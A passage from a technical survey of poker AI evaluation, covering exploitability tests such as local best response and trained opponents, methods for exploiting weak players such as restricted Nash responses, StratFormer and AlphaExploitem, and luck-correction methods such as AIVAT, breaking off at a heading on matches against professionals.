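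Act1 had lost to Slumbot in the competition but lost less to LBR than Slumbot did. This suggests that Act1 was closer to equilibrium, though a better tester might have found a larger flaw in it. The competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not in the test. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because its designers had removed much of its randomness to fit the competition's disk limit.

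Most of the loss came from card abstraction, the grouping of similar hands. LBR won 4,743 and 4,789 mbb/hand from the two Hyperborean programs when it used only the bet sizes they had been trained on. The programs never had to interpret an unfamiliar bet, so bet translation can't explain these losses. Allowing LBR 56 bet sizes added about 300 mbb/hand against the 2013 program and nothing against the 2014 one.

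A program can be highly exploitable even without card abstraction. Lisý and Bowling also tested "Full Cards", which distinguished every hand but included only two bet sizes, the pot and all in. Even with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200, its strategy filled almost two terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to compute. LBR won 2,403 mbb/hand from it by betting other amounts, which Full Cards treated as one of its two sizes. Choosing between those sizes at random instead of by a fixed rule reduced the loss only to about 1,981. LBR still won 1,849 when its bets were limited to the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all in.

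These results are for programs from 2013 to 2016 that computed their whole strategy before play. Lisý and Bowling concluded that getting close to equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would require an entirely different approach.

### When the bound comes out too low

Full Cards also provided the clearest example of LBR failing. With only two bet sizes, the game was small enough to compute an exact best response, which won 90 mbb/hand against Full Cards, while LBR with the same sizes lost 536. LBR won 2,403 mbb/hand when it had more bets to choose from, so its loss with two sizes did not show that Full Cards was hard to exploit.

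However, giving LBR more bets doesn't always help. In the earlier table, it won five to eight times as much from three of the programs when it had to wait until the turn before using its 56 bets. LBR could have waited without being forced to, but its calculation assumes that nobody will bet again, so it compares betting now with never betting at all, rather than with betting later.

LBR was the program in the earlier example that moved all in too soon against an opponent who calls every bet. The best possible result there comes from waiting for the river, when a player's chance of beating a random hand is spread roughly evenly between zero and one. The better half of its hands then wins three quarters of the time, and with stacks of 200 big blinds the profit is

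$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac14\right)\times200=50\text{ big blinds per hand.}$$

Local best response (LBR) averaged only 34 when it could bet from the start. It got the full 50 when it could bet only on the river, and nothing when it could only fold or call.

Another reason waiting helps against ordinary programs is that calling on the early rounds keeps them in the hand and lets the pot grow, so their later mistakes cost more.

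Researchers therefore run LBR with several settings and report the highest result. Because the results are noisy, this biases the reported figure slightly upward, but the bias hardly matters when the margins of error are around 150 mbb/hand and the results are in the thousands.

### DeepStack under the same test

DeepStack was a natural candidate for LBR because it solves each position afresh, using the actual cards and the opponent's actual bet. Its calculation is also deterministic. It plays at random, but the probabilities are always the same in the same situation, so it has a fixed strategy that a tester can measure. Moravčík and colleagues, who included Lisý and Bowling, ran four settings. All figures are in mbb/hand:

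| What LBR could do | Slumbot 2016 | Always folding | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call throughout | 522 | 250 | −424 | −428 ± 87 |
| Bet the pot or all in on the turn and river | 4,020 | 750 | −536 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes on the turn and river | 3,763 | 750 | 2,403 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes on the flop only | 1,227 | 750 | 1,008 | −602 ± 214 |

LBR lost to DeepStack every time. The last setting targeted the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its neural networks.

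A player who always folds is a useful test of LBR because its exploitability is known to be 750. LBR wins exactly that amount when it can bet. Without bets, LBR wins only 250, because the player checks when there is no bet to fold to and so loses only its small blind.

A program may be highly exploitable even if LBR fails to exploit it. Full Cards looks as solid as DeepStack in the first two rows, but in the third it loses more than three times as much as a player who always folds. The better evidence for DeepStack is that it also beat LBR in the last two rows, where every other program lost. It evidently doesn't have the large flaws that LBR found in the others, such as confusing different hands or misreading unusual bets.

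DeepStack might still have flaws that take planning to exploit, such as a weakness to players who check strong hands in order to raise later. LBR also never bet before the flop in any of the four settings, so the test didn't cover DeepStack's responses to unusual opening raises. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs or finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search than LBR. Schmid, one of DeepStack's designers, takes the results as a sign that it is closer to optimal play than those programs.

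Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability shrinks as the networks become more accurate and the solver runs longer, but the proof assumes that the solver considers every legal bet. DeepStack considers only a few, to keep up with human players, so the proof doesn't settle how exploitable it is. LBR results for three different sets of bets were −479, −383 and −406, with margins of about 217 over 10,000 hands, which were too wide to show which set was best.

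### Training an opponent

LBR's assumption about later play limits what it can find, and its rules apply only to poker. In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), Finbarr Timbers and colleagues replaced those rules with reinforcement learning against the program's fixed strategy.

Their learner tracks the program's exact range, as LBR does. To choose an action, it draws a hand for the program from that range and plays out a possible continuation. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the value of positions where the search stops. The learner repeats this 800 times and favours the actions that the search tried most. The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the final result of the hand.

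In Leduc hold'em, the learner won 86% as much as an exact best response against random play, and 93% as much against a program trained by a simple policy-gradient method. That program was slightly more exploitable than random play. A near-perfect equilibrium player beat it by only 0.72 chips per hand, while the learner won about 2.2.

Timbers and colleagues also tested three simple strategies in hold'em. The table gives half of their published sums over the two seats, in mbb/hand:

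| Strategy | Exact exploitability | Learned opponent | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always call | 1,165 | 805 | 1,155 |
| Random play | 4,400 | 4,355 | 2,845 |

LBR does well against the caller because its assumption about later play is exactly right for that opponent. Beating a random player takes planning over several bets, which the learner can do and LBR can't.

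The paper's text describes this game as no-limit, but the caption of its results table labels it limit, and the numbers are consistent with limit. In no-limit with 200-big-blind stacks, always calling would be exploitable for about 50,000 mbb/hand. The results therefore support the method in a large poker game but don't show that it works in full no-limit hold'em, and none of the three strategies is a serious opponent.

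A learned opponent can also fail because its training fails. In chess, the learner found a way to beat an early version of a program but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against the later versions, and so had no successes to learn from. In Go, the learner did beat a strong program. It led the program to end games in positions that the computer scoring rules counted as lost, a weakness that LBR's designers could hardly have written a rule to look for.

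Training also takes a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 specialised processors for a day. In Leduc, the learner took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation does in 30 microseconds. The paper recommends exact exploitability wherever it is feasible and still considers LBR a strong method for poker. Training time may itself be informative, since a program is safer in practice if its weakness takes a week to find rather than an hour.

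### Searching past the next few moves

A compromise between LBR and full training is to search a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) shows that if the estimate assumes perfect play, the search will miss any mistake the opponent makes beyond those moves.

The example is a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board with a single one-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so a player who hides the ship there always wins. A search that covers only the opponent's first one or two moves finds no benefit in that corner and wins 25% of the time.

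Milec and colleagues replace the assumption with samples of the opponent's real strategy, played against a small set of possible continuations for the tester. In Leduc, one test opponent checked or folded in the first round, then bet or called in the second, but folded when it could no longer raise. The older search won an average of 1 chip per hand against it, and the new one won 4.2. Against 1,000 randomly generated strategies, the gain was much smaller, from 2.48 to 2.54. Such a tester might improve on LBR in hold'em, but they tested it only in Leduc and Battleships.

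### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

LBR is still in use. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a no-limit hold'em program by self-play for four days. The program can bet any amount and does no search during play. In 900,000 hands against the current Slumbot, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/hand, a statistical tie.

The paper reports an LBR value of −1,622.7 ± 158.9 for the finished program but doesn't state whose winnings this represents. A graph labeled as head-to-head performance shows LBR alongside Slumbot, which suggests that the program lost about 1,623 mbb/hand to LBR. If so, the program would lose at least twice as much to a best response as it would by folding every hand, though LBR won much less from it than the 4,020 mbb/hand it won from the 2016 Slumbot with the same bets. If the number is instead LBR's own result,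 LBR lost to the program and found no weakness in it.

Early training runs by Kubíček and colleagues show why such a test is useful. New versions of the program kept beating old ones while doing worse against Slumbot. Some bets had disappeared from self-play, and the program had lost its ability to respond to them. The researchers reduced the problem partly by making the program choose a random type of action 1% of the time. Testing one version with LBR took about 12 processor-hours, compared with 120 for a match against Slumbot.

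Researchers also estimated exploitability in smaller games by training opponents with reinforcement learning. Some estimates were negative because the trained opponent lost to the strategy under test. Training one opponent could take 12 hours, three times as long as the longest training run for that strategy.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used trained opponents to test Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, which is a bluffing game about the digits in the players' hidden numbers. The researchers froze a version of Solly and trained a separate opponent for each seat, checking progress over 1,000 rounds of play after every 5,000 training steps. Against more advanced versions of Solly, the opponent's average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round. Solly may have become harder to exploit, or the same amount of training may no longer have been enough to find its weaknesses.

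The published evidence on the strongest current solvers comes mainly from matches. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that the commercial program GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot in 2022 by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 (194 mbb/hand) over 150,000 hands. The match gives a lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability but none on GTO Wizard AI's. Reddi and colleagues report exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker but use matches against ReBeL for hold'em. No LBR result appears to have been published for GTO Wizard AI or for any language model.

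### What access the test needs

Like the exact calculation, LBR needs action probabilities that hand histories and ordinary matches don't reveal. It needs them only for situations that arise in play, but in each situation it needs them for every hand the program could hold, not just the one it was dealt. Lisý and Bowling could test Slumbot and Act1 only because the designers supplied their programs and built an interface for these queries. A public service that lets people play against a solver, as GTO Wizard's benchmark does, needn't reveal any probabilities.

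LBR can use estimated probabilities when exact ones aren't available. Some programs choose at random how to interpret an unfamiliar bet, so the tester has to query them repeatedly and average the answers. Errors in that average make LBR play worse, but the bound remains valid as long as the program makes a fresh random choice for the action it actually plays. Otherwise, the tester could see that choice in advance, which no legal opponent could do.

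With a language model, the number of queries becomes the obstacle. Suppose the model acts once in each betting round, and LBR considers two bet sizes on the turn and two on the river. Updating the range takes 1,225 queries before the flop, 1,081 on the flop, 1,035 on the turn and 990 on the river. Valuing the four bets takes another 4,050, for a total of 8,381 queries per hand. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting may reach a different decision each time, so the tester has to repeat each query to estimate how likely each action is. At 50 repetitions per query, one hand takes about 419,000 runs. The tester also has to clear the model's record of earlier hands, or the model's strategy may change during the test.

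An opponent trained only by playing against the model doesn't need access to the model's action probabilities, but it may need a very large number of hands. The lower bound on exploitability that takes the least computation is the model's average loss in an ordinary match against a solver, though an opponent designed to exploit the model's particular mistakes could win far more.

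## Exploiting weak opponents without becoming exploitable

Low exploitability limits how much a player can lose, but it doesn't measure how much the player wins from opponents who make mistakes. The computer competition's total-winnings event rewarded those winnings. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) note that the event's two most recent winners at the time had lost to some of the other programs but had won enough from the weakest to finish first.

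Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the problem. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The equilibrium strategy is to play all three equally often, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Always playing paper wins an average of a quarter of a point per game against this one, but an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every time.

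There are compromises, and some are better than others:

| Strategy | Average win against the rock-heavy player | Average loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |
| Always-paper strategy in a third of games, all three equally in the rest | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The last two strategies carry the same risk, but the last one wins twice as much. Rock earns nothing from this opponent, but it beats the scissors that would beat paper. Most research on exploiting opponents looks for poker strategies that, like the last one, win more for the same risk.

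### Modelling the opponent

A player first needs an estimate of the opponent's strategy. The Bayesian approach of Southey and colleagues starts from a prior belief, which acts like a set of imaginary observations. Suppose a player begins with ten imaginary throws each of rock, paper and scissors, and then sees 14 rocks in 20 real throws. The raw share of rock is 70%, but the estimate is

$$\frac{10+14}{30+20}=48\%.$$

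The prior keeps a short lucky run from changing the estimate too much. In poker, the player needs such an estimate for every information set.

The simplest use of the model is to play a best response to it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested this in limit hold'em. They watched seven programs play, usually for 5 million hands each, and counted how often each program took each action in a simplified version of the game. Wherever they had no data, they assumed that the program would call. They then computed a best response to each model and played it against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. Results are in mbb/hand:

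| Strategy | Against its intended opponent | Average over all eight | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | +137 | −129 | −231 |
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Best response to S1239 | +106 | +3 | −89 |
| Near-equilibrium program | none | +56 | 0 (against itself) |

The near-equilibrium program won only 93 mbb/hand from A60, a very weak player, while the best response to A60 won 2,170. But the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. Even a small error in the opponent model substantially reduces winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it ran, yet the best response to S1399 won about 30% less from S1239 than the best response to S1239 did.

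### Training against a mixture

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. They modify the game so that, with probability $p$, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand, and otherwise plays freely. The player doesn't know which case applies. A solver then finds an equilibrium of the modified game, which ranges from ordinary equilibrium play when $p$ is zero to a best response to the model when $p$ is one.

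In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is to play all three equally when $p$ is below 2/3, the strategy in the table's last row when $p$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when $p$ is above 8/9. Johanson and colleagues proved that any strategy that wins more against the model is also more exploitable.

In poker, the first small departures from equilibrium are often the most valuable. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) gave a solver the exact strategy of a Leduc player who calls far too often. With $p$ at one half, the response won 46% as much as a full best response but was only 6% as exploitable.

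These results assume that the model is right. Johanson and Bowling tested responses to a slightly over-aggressive limit hold'em program from which no strategy in their simplified game could win more than 28 mbb/hand. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, relying more on the model by raising $p$ made the response more exploitable and reduced its winnings from the real program. At 200 hands an hour, 100,000 hands take 500 hours, and the researchers could see both players' cards in every hand.

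The kind of data matters too. A million hands of the target playing against itself were useless, because it never entered many of the situations that a counter-strategy would create. The researchers got better data by having it play a program that never folds and calls or raises at random. Their alternative, the data biased response, sets $p$ separately at each information set according to how much data the model has there, so the opponent is free to play well wherever the player knows little about it.

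### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Safe exploitation, which Ganzfried and Sandholm studied in a 2015 paper, has the stricter aim of averaging at least the value of the game over the whole match, even if the opponent has been setting a trap. The player therefore starts at equilibrium and keeps a running total of how much its own play has gained, on average, from the opponent's mistakes. It can deviate from equilibrium only as far as that total would cover the worst possible loss.

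In Kuhn poker, for example, player two should never call a bet with the jack, because calling loses two chips and folding loses only one. If player one bets every king and player two always makes this mistake, player two gives away a sixth of a chip per hand on average. After 30 hands, player one has gained about five chips from the mistake and can risk them on a strategy that might be exploitable.

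The total must exclude luck. Suppose a player risks whatever it has won so far against an opponent who has made no mistakes. After a lucky start the player takes risks and loses on average, and after an unlucky start it returns to equilibrium and only breaks even, so overall it averages less than the value of the game.

Safe exploitation can't win anything in the rock-paper-scissors example, because the rock-heavy player loses nothing to equilibrium play and so there are never any winnings to risk. The method also needs to know the value of the game, which is unavailable in no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, replace that value with the worst-case result of an approximate equilibrium strategy. This makes the method usable with imperfect strategies, but a weaker starting strategy gives a weaker guarantee.

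### StratFormer

Two systems from 2026 use neural networks that learn to adapt during a match. StratFormer, by Caen and colleagues, tracks how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation, such as when facing a raise. The network takes these rates as input along with the cards and bets, and it can use about 375 hands of history.

In the first phase of training, the program plays an equilibrium strategy and learns to predict its opponents' actions. In the second, it learns to choose best-response actions, with a pull toward equilibrium that is weaker against worse opponents. The pull is zero for any opponent with an exploitability of at least 0.40 big blinds per hand (the paper's unit, although Leduc has only antes).

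The researchers made 50 training opponents by shifting the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy, for instance toward more calling. They tested the program on 12 new ones, made the same way from six playing styles at two strengths. Each test had three runs of 3,000 hands, and equilibrium play faced the same opponents on the same deals. The table shows how much more StratFormer won than equilibrium play, in big blinds per hand:

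| Opponent's style | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Raises too often | +0.173 | +0.821 |
| Loose and aggressive | −0.020 | +0.193 |
| Passive | −0.058 | +0.139 |
| Folds too often | −0.021 | +0.084 |
| Tight and passive | +0.071 | +0.046 |
| Calls too often | −0.171 | +0.013 |

The average gain is 0.106, but nearly two thirds of it comes from the most reckless opponent. Without that opponent, the average is 0.041. The program lost the most against the mild over-caller, and Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too often against an opponent that rarely folds.

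Many of the smaller differences may be luck. The published margins of error are 1.96 times the standard error, but with only three runs they should be about 4.3 times. With these wider margins, five of the gains and one of the losses are still clear.

Against equilibrium play, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than an equilibrium player would have. A version trained without the two phases or any pull toward equilibrium gained almost as much from weak opponents (0.102) but scored −0.101 against equilibrium play. A version with a strong constant pull scored +0.010 against equilibrium play but did 0.042 worse against the weak opponents than an equilibrium player would have.

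This comparison may overstate the full system's advantage. Its −0.050 is a difference between two results, and its actual average against equilibrium was −0.086. The other versions' scores are labeled as expected value. If they are plain averages, the two-phase training reduced the loss only from 0.101 to 0.086.

### AlphaExploitem

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) has the network learn which statistics to use. The network's input includes every action and revealed card from earlier hands against the same opponent. One part of the network condenses each past hand into a list of numbers, and another combines those lists into a description of the session. Separate parts process the current hand.

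The researchers used PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, to train the program against three groups of opponents: its strongest past versions, a wider set of older versions, and a fixed set of weak players written by hand. In Leduc there were eight weak players, including one that raises 95% of the time and one that always calls. The researchers trained the système eight times from different random starts and tested it against both the players used in training and new ones. The listed episode length is 100, apparently the number of hands in a session.

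The table gives average winnings per hand. The paper uses chips and big blinds interchangeably, but its figure for random play in Leduc matches the known value in chips. The last row gives the most that any strategy could win from each opponent, averaged across opponents.

| | Leduc, training players | Leduc, new players | Kuhn, training players | Kuhn, new players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
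| AlphaExploitem, history hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Best response | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much from the new Leduc players as equilibrium play did. Without the history of earlier hands, it did about as well as equilibrium play, so nearly all of its advantage came from using that history, which is good evidence that the program adapts.

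The results are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that AlphaExploitem does as well against new players as familiar ones. The new Leduc players were easier to beat, but the program won 60% of the available chips from them, compared with 72% from the training players. In Kuhn, the share fell from 94% to about half.

Murgoci and colleagues also played the program against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc, and the program's losses shrank toward zero during training. They treat this as a check that exploiting weak players did not make the program weak itself. But playing against an equilibrium strategy is a poor test for such weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, but any opponent who expects it can win every game. Neither this paper nor the StratFormer paper reports how exploitable its adaptive program is.

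### Beyond small games and scripted players

Both systems were tested against opponents much like those they trained on. The same procedure generated StratFormer's training and test players, and the rates it tracks directly reflect their biases. AlphaExploitem's new players include one that raises 75% of the time, compared with 95% for a training player. The new players are also very weak. A best response wins an average of 1.92 chips per hand against them, compared with 2.37 against random play.

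Real opponents may make small errors in many places rather than a large one in a single place, and small errors are hard to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent chooses an action 28% of the time when 10% would be correct. Their test is deliberately strict, since it monitors 30 frequencies at once and ignores small deviations. Even after they pooled similar situations, 800 hands of Leduc gave only tens of observations per pool. Their program found something to exploit in one of 12 such opponents after 800 hands, and in seven after 5,000.

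Hold'em has far more situations to learn, and people change how they play. AlphaExploitem's Kuhn test included one player that switched styles every 50 hands, but no test player in either study reacted to the program's play. The search method of Milec and colleagues avoids solving the whole game, but it requires the opponent's strategy in advance.

The limit hold'em experiments show that exploitation can work in a large game when researchers have millions of fully visible hands. There is little good evidence that programs can learn to exploit opponents quickly in no-limit. Li reports that an adaptive program built from language models won 1,577 chips per hand from a player who folds to any bet. Under the stated rules, that player can't lose more than its big blind of 100 chips in a hand, so the figure must be wrong. The same family of programs lost slightly to Slumbot.

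### The two numbers to report

A fair evaluation should report how much more a program wins than equilibrium play does against specified opponents it has not trained on, and how exploitable the program was while winning it. Li and Huang report both. Their program estimates the opponent's biases cautiously and computes restricted responses for several values of $p$. It then calculates each candidate's exact exploitability and plays only those within a limit of 0.15 chips per hand. They tested it on 24 scripted Leduc opponents, with ten runs of 800 hands each:

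| Method | Gain over equilibrium play (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability during play |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The second method won slightly more than the third but was almost 14 times as exploitable. The third method's safety limited its winnings to only 18% of what was available. Its guarantee is also looser than that of safe exploitation, because it can risk 0.15 chips on every hand even if the opponent has made no mistakes.

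The gains in the table come from the last fifth of each match, when the programs had already learned what they could. A fair figure would include every hand, because programs win less while they are still learning and real matches may be short.

The exploitability figure should be the highest the program reached, because an opponent can play badly until the program begins to exploit it, then switch to a best response. Li and Huang tested their program against such an opponent. Without the limit, the program lost 1.25 chips per hand over the match, and with the limit it lost 0.009.

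Researchers could measure StratFormer and AlphaExploitem the same way in Leduc. If they held the record of earlier hands fixed, each network would have an ordinary strategy for the next hand, and they could calculate that strategy's exploitability exactly. In no-limit hold'em, they could find only a lower bound.

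## Separating skill from luck in matches

A win rate is an average over a limited number of hands, so it reflects the luck of the deal as well as the quality of play. In no-limit hold'em, luck can hide the difference between a good player and a bad one for many thousands of hands.

### The standard error of a win rate

If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $n$ independent hands has a standard error of

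$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

In about 95% of matches, the observed win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Papers usually report this range as the margin of error.

DeepStack's match against professionals provides a realistic value for $\sigma$. Moravčík and colleagues report a margin of 220 mbb/hand over 44,852 hands, which implies a standard deviation of

$$\frac{220}{1.96}\times\sqrt{44{,}852}\approx 23{,}800\text{ mbb},$$

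or about 24 big blinds per hand. A match of 3,799 hands would then have a standard error of $24/\sqrt{3{,}799}\approx0.39$ big blinds per hand, or 39 bb/100. The 95% margin is ±76 bb/100, about as much as a player loses by folding every hand.

For the margin to shrink to 5 bb/100, a good win rate for a professional, a match would need

$$\left(\frac{1.96\times24}{0.05}\right)^2\approx885{,}000\text{ hands},$$

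which takes more than 4,400 hours at 200 hands an hour. Even then, a player whose true win rate was 5 bb/100 would have only an even chance of a statistically significant result.

The deviation also varies between matches. For the professionals who played 3,000 hands against DeepStack, the published margins imply deviations of 16 to 28 big blinds per hand. Researchers should therefore calculate the deviation from the hands of their own match.

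Claudico's 2015 loss to professionals shows how much play it can take to separate skill from luck. The match lasted seven days and 80,000 hands, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

### Replaying deals and adjusting all-ins

In a duplicate match, the players play every deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Suppose program A holds a pair of kings against program B's queens and wins 40 big blinds. In the replay, A holds the queens and loses 25. A finishes 15 big blinds ahead because it won more with the kings than B did.

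If the two results have a correlation of $\rho$, their average has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is zero for unrelated hands and usually negative in a duplicate match, because cards that help a player in one hand hurt that player in the other. A correlation of −0.5 would halve the number of hands needed. Since the two hands in a pair are not independent, researchers should calculate the standard error from each pair's combined result.

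Replaying the deal doesn't remove the luck of random actions. It also works less well when the two hands develop differently, for example when A folds on the flop and B stays in to see a lucky river card. People would recognise a deal they had just played, so a human match needs a team of two people who cannot communicate and whose results are combined.

All-in adjustment removes a different part of the luck. Once both players are all in, neither has any decisions left, so a researcher can replace the actual result with the average over all the cards that could still come. In the earlier example, a pair of kings had 35 chances in 44 of beating a flush draw after the turn. If each player has put in 200 chips, the adjusted profit for the kings is

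$$\frac{35}{44}\times400-200\approx118\text{ chips},$$

whether or not the flush comes. But the adjustment affects only hands in which the players are all in before the river, and it removes only the luck of the cards still to come. A player who got all in with kings against queens still gets credit for having been dealt the kings.

### AIVAT, worked through in Kuhn poker

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, applies a similar correction to every deal and to the random actions of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. At each of these points, the evaluator estimates what every possible card or action is worth. If $X$ is the result of the hand, the corrected result is

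$$Y=X+\sum_h\left[\sum_a p_h(a)\,v_h(a)-v_h(a_h)\right].$$

The outer sum covers each point $h$ where a card was dealt or the known player acted. $p_h(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$, $v_h(a)$ is its estimated value, and $a_h$ is the outcome that occurred. The term in brackets is negative after a lucky card or action and positive after an unlucky one.

Suppose a program plays second in Kuhn poker and follows the equilibrium strategy described earlier. After a check, it bets every king, a third of its jacks and no queens. The evaluator uses the game's equilibrium values, under which the program wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand before the cards are dealt. In one hand, the opponent gets the queen and the program gets the jack, a deal worth −2/3 of a chip to the program. The evaluator therefore adds $1/18+2/3$, or about 0.72, to the program's result to correct for the bad deal.

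The opponent checks with a queen and would call a bet a third of the time. For the program, which holds the jack, a bluff is therefore worth 0 and a check is worth −1. The program bluffs a third of the time, so its average before acting is −2/3. If it happens to bluff, the evaluator subtracts the 0.67 it gained over that average by luck. If it checks, the evaluator adds 0.33.

| What happens | Result | Correction for the deal | Correction for the action | Corrected result |
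|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks | −1 | +0.72 | +0.33 | 0.06 |
| Program bluffs, opponent folds | +1 | +0.72 | −0.67 | 1.06 |
| Program bluffs, opponent calls | −2 | +0.72 | −0.67 | −1.94 |

The only remaining difference comes from whether the opponent calls or folds, which the evaluator cannot correct for without knowing the opponent's strategy. When the opponent also plays the equilibrium, the standard deviation over all six deals falls from 1.18 chips to 0.38.

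The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so dividing the standard deviation by three divides the number of hands by nine.

The full method goes one step further. The opponent can't see the program's card, so it would have acted the same way whichever card the program held. The evaluator can therefore average over all the cards with which the program might have made the same bet. When the opponent has the queen, the program bets all its kings and a third of its jacks, so a bet means a king three quarters of the time. If the queen calls, the program's average result is

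$$\tfrac34\times2-\tfrac14\times2=1\text{ chip},$$

and if the queen folds, the program also wins one chip. With the other corrections averaged the same way, every hand in this example has a corrected result of exactly 1/18. If the opponent makes a real mistake, such as calling a bet with the jack, the corrected result rises by one chip, which is what the mistake cost.

### Why a bad estimate doesn't bias the result

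Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that bluffing with the jack in that hand is worth 5 chips and checking is worth −1. The estimated average is then $\frac13\times5-\frac23=1$. The correction is −4 after a bluff and +2 after a check, and its average is

$$\tfrac13\times(-4)+\tfrac23\times2=0.$$

The same cancellation happens for any set of estimates, because the formula weights the estimates it subtracts by the program's own action probabilities. Bad estimates therefore leave the average result over many hands unchanged, but in this case they add noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 chips whenever the situation arises.

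*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) describes this problem in the hands played by Pluribus. Kim and Sandholm trained a value model on small samples of the hands and used it to correct for the cards, but the standard error rose from 88 mbb/hand for the plain chip count to 99. They then gave less weight to hands where the model was unsure of its estimates, which lowered the standard error to 75. They report that this requires 43% fewer hands, but that is relative to the unweighted correction, and the reduction relative to the plain chip count is 27%. Weighting can also introduce bias, although they estimate that it was small here.

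Burch and colleagues measured the benefit in Leduc and no-limit hold'em. The table gives standard deviations per hand, in chips for Leduc and in big blinds for no-limit, which was played with stacks of 100 big blinds.

| Players | Chip count | Corrected for cards only | Full AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, equilibrium player against itself | 3.51 | 2.33 | 0.006 |
| Leduc, equilibrium player against one that calls or raises at random | 5.76 | 4.41 | 1.44 |
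| No-limit, weak program against itself | 13.0 | 10.6 | 4.0 |

The first row is nearly an ideal case, because the estimates came from the same equilibrium that both players used. In the second row, the estimates assumed an equilibrium opponent and were less accurate. Using the random player's strategy as well made the result noisier, with a deviation of 1.78. The no-limit estimates came from a tiny, simplified game in which most combinations of cards were indistinguishable, but they still cut the deviation to less than a third.

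Better estimates further reduce the number of hands needed. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) examined 71,439 hands that 15 language-model agents had played against the solver GTO Wizard AI. The correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54, and so the standard deviation by a factor of about seven. This is well above the tenfold reduction in hands that *GTO Wizard Benchmark* claims.

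### Whose strategy must be known

AIVAT can correct for luck in the cards because their probabilities are always known. To correct for chance in the players' actions as well, it needs the exact action probabilities of at least one player. In a match between a solver and a language model, these can come from the solver, so the evaluator doesn't need the language model's probabilities. This makes AIVAT much easier to use than exploitability tests, which need the probabilities of the player under test.

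The evaluator also needs the private cards of the player whose strategy is unknown, including folded hands, so the method suits match organisers better than people working from public hand histories. Without either player's probabilities, the evaluator can correct only for the cards. In the no-limit test, that correction reduced the deviation by just 18%.

The probabilities must be the ones the player used. If a program reports bluffing a third of the time but actually bluffs half the time, the corrections no longer average zero and the result is biased.

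### Choosing estimates and match length in advance

AIVAT is unbiased only if the evaluator chooses the value estimates without looking at the hands being evaluated. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this by adjusting the estimates to fit the Pluribus hands. One set of estimates made every player, including Pluribus, appear to win by more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other sets, they could "prove" that any given player had won, or had lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. They know of no published match in which anyone made this error.

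The estimates can still improve during a match. Li and colleagues prove that an evaluator may learn from earlier hands, as long as the estimates for each hand are fixed before that hand begins.

Stopping a match early can also produce a false result. An ordinary 95% margin is valid for a number of hands chosen in advance. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 matches with a true win rate of zero. They checked the margin after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th and stopped each match as soon as the result looked significant. This procedure produced a false winner or loser in 61% of the matches, typically after about 59 hands.

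A confidence sequence uses wider margins to allow repeated checking. The practical version in the paper still gave false results in 10.4% of simulated matches, about twice the intended rate. When the true win rate was 10 bb/100, it detected the difference within 5,000 corrected hands 81% of the time. The paper also describes an exact version, which requires a proven limit on how large a corrected result can be. Li and colleagues have such a limit for Leduc but not for no-limit hold'em.

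### Three matches against professionals

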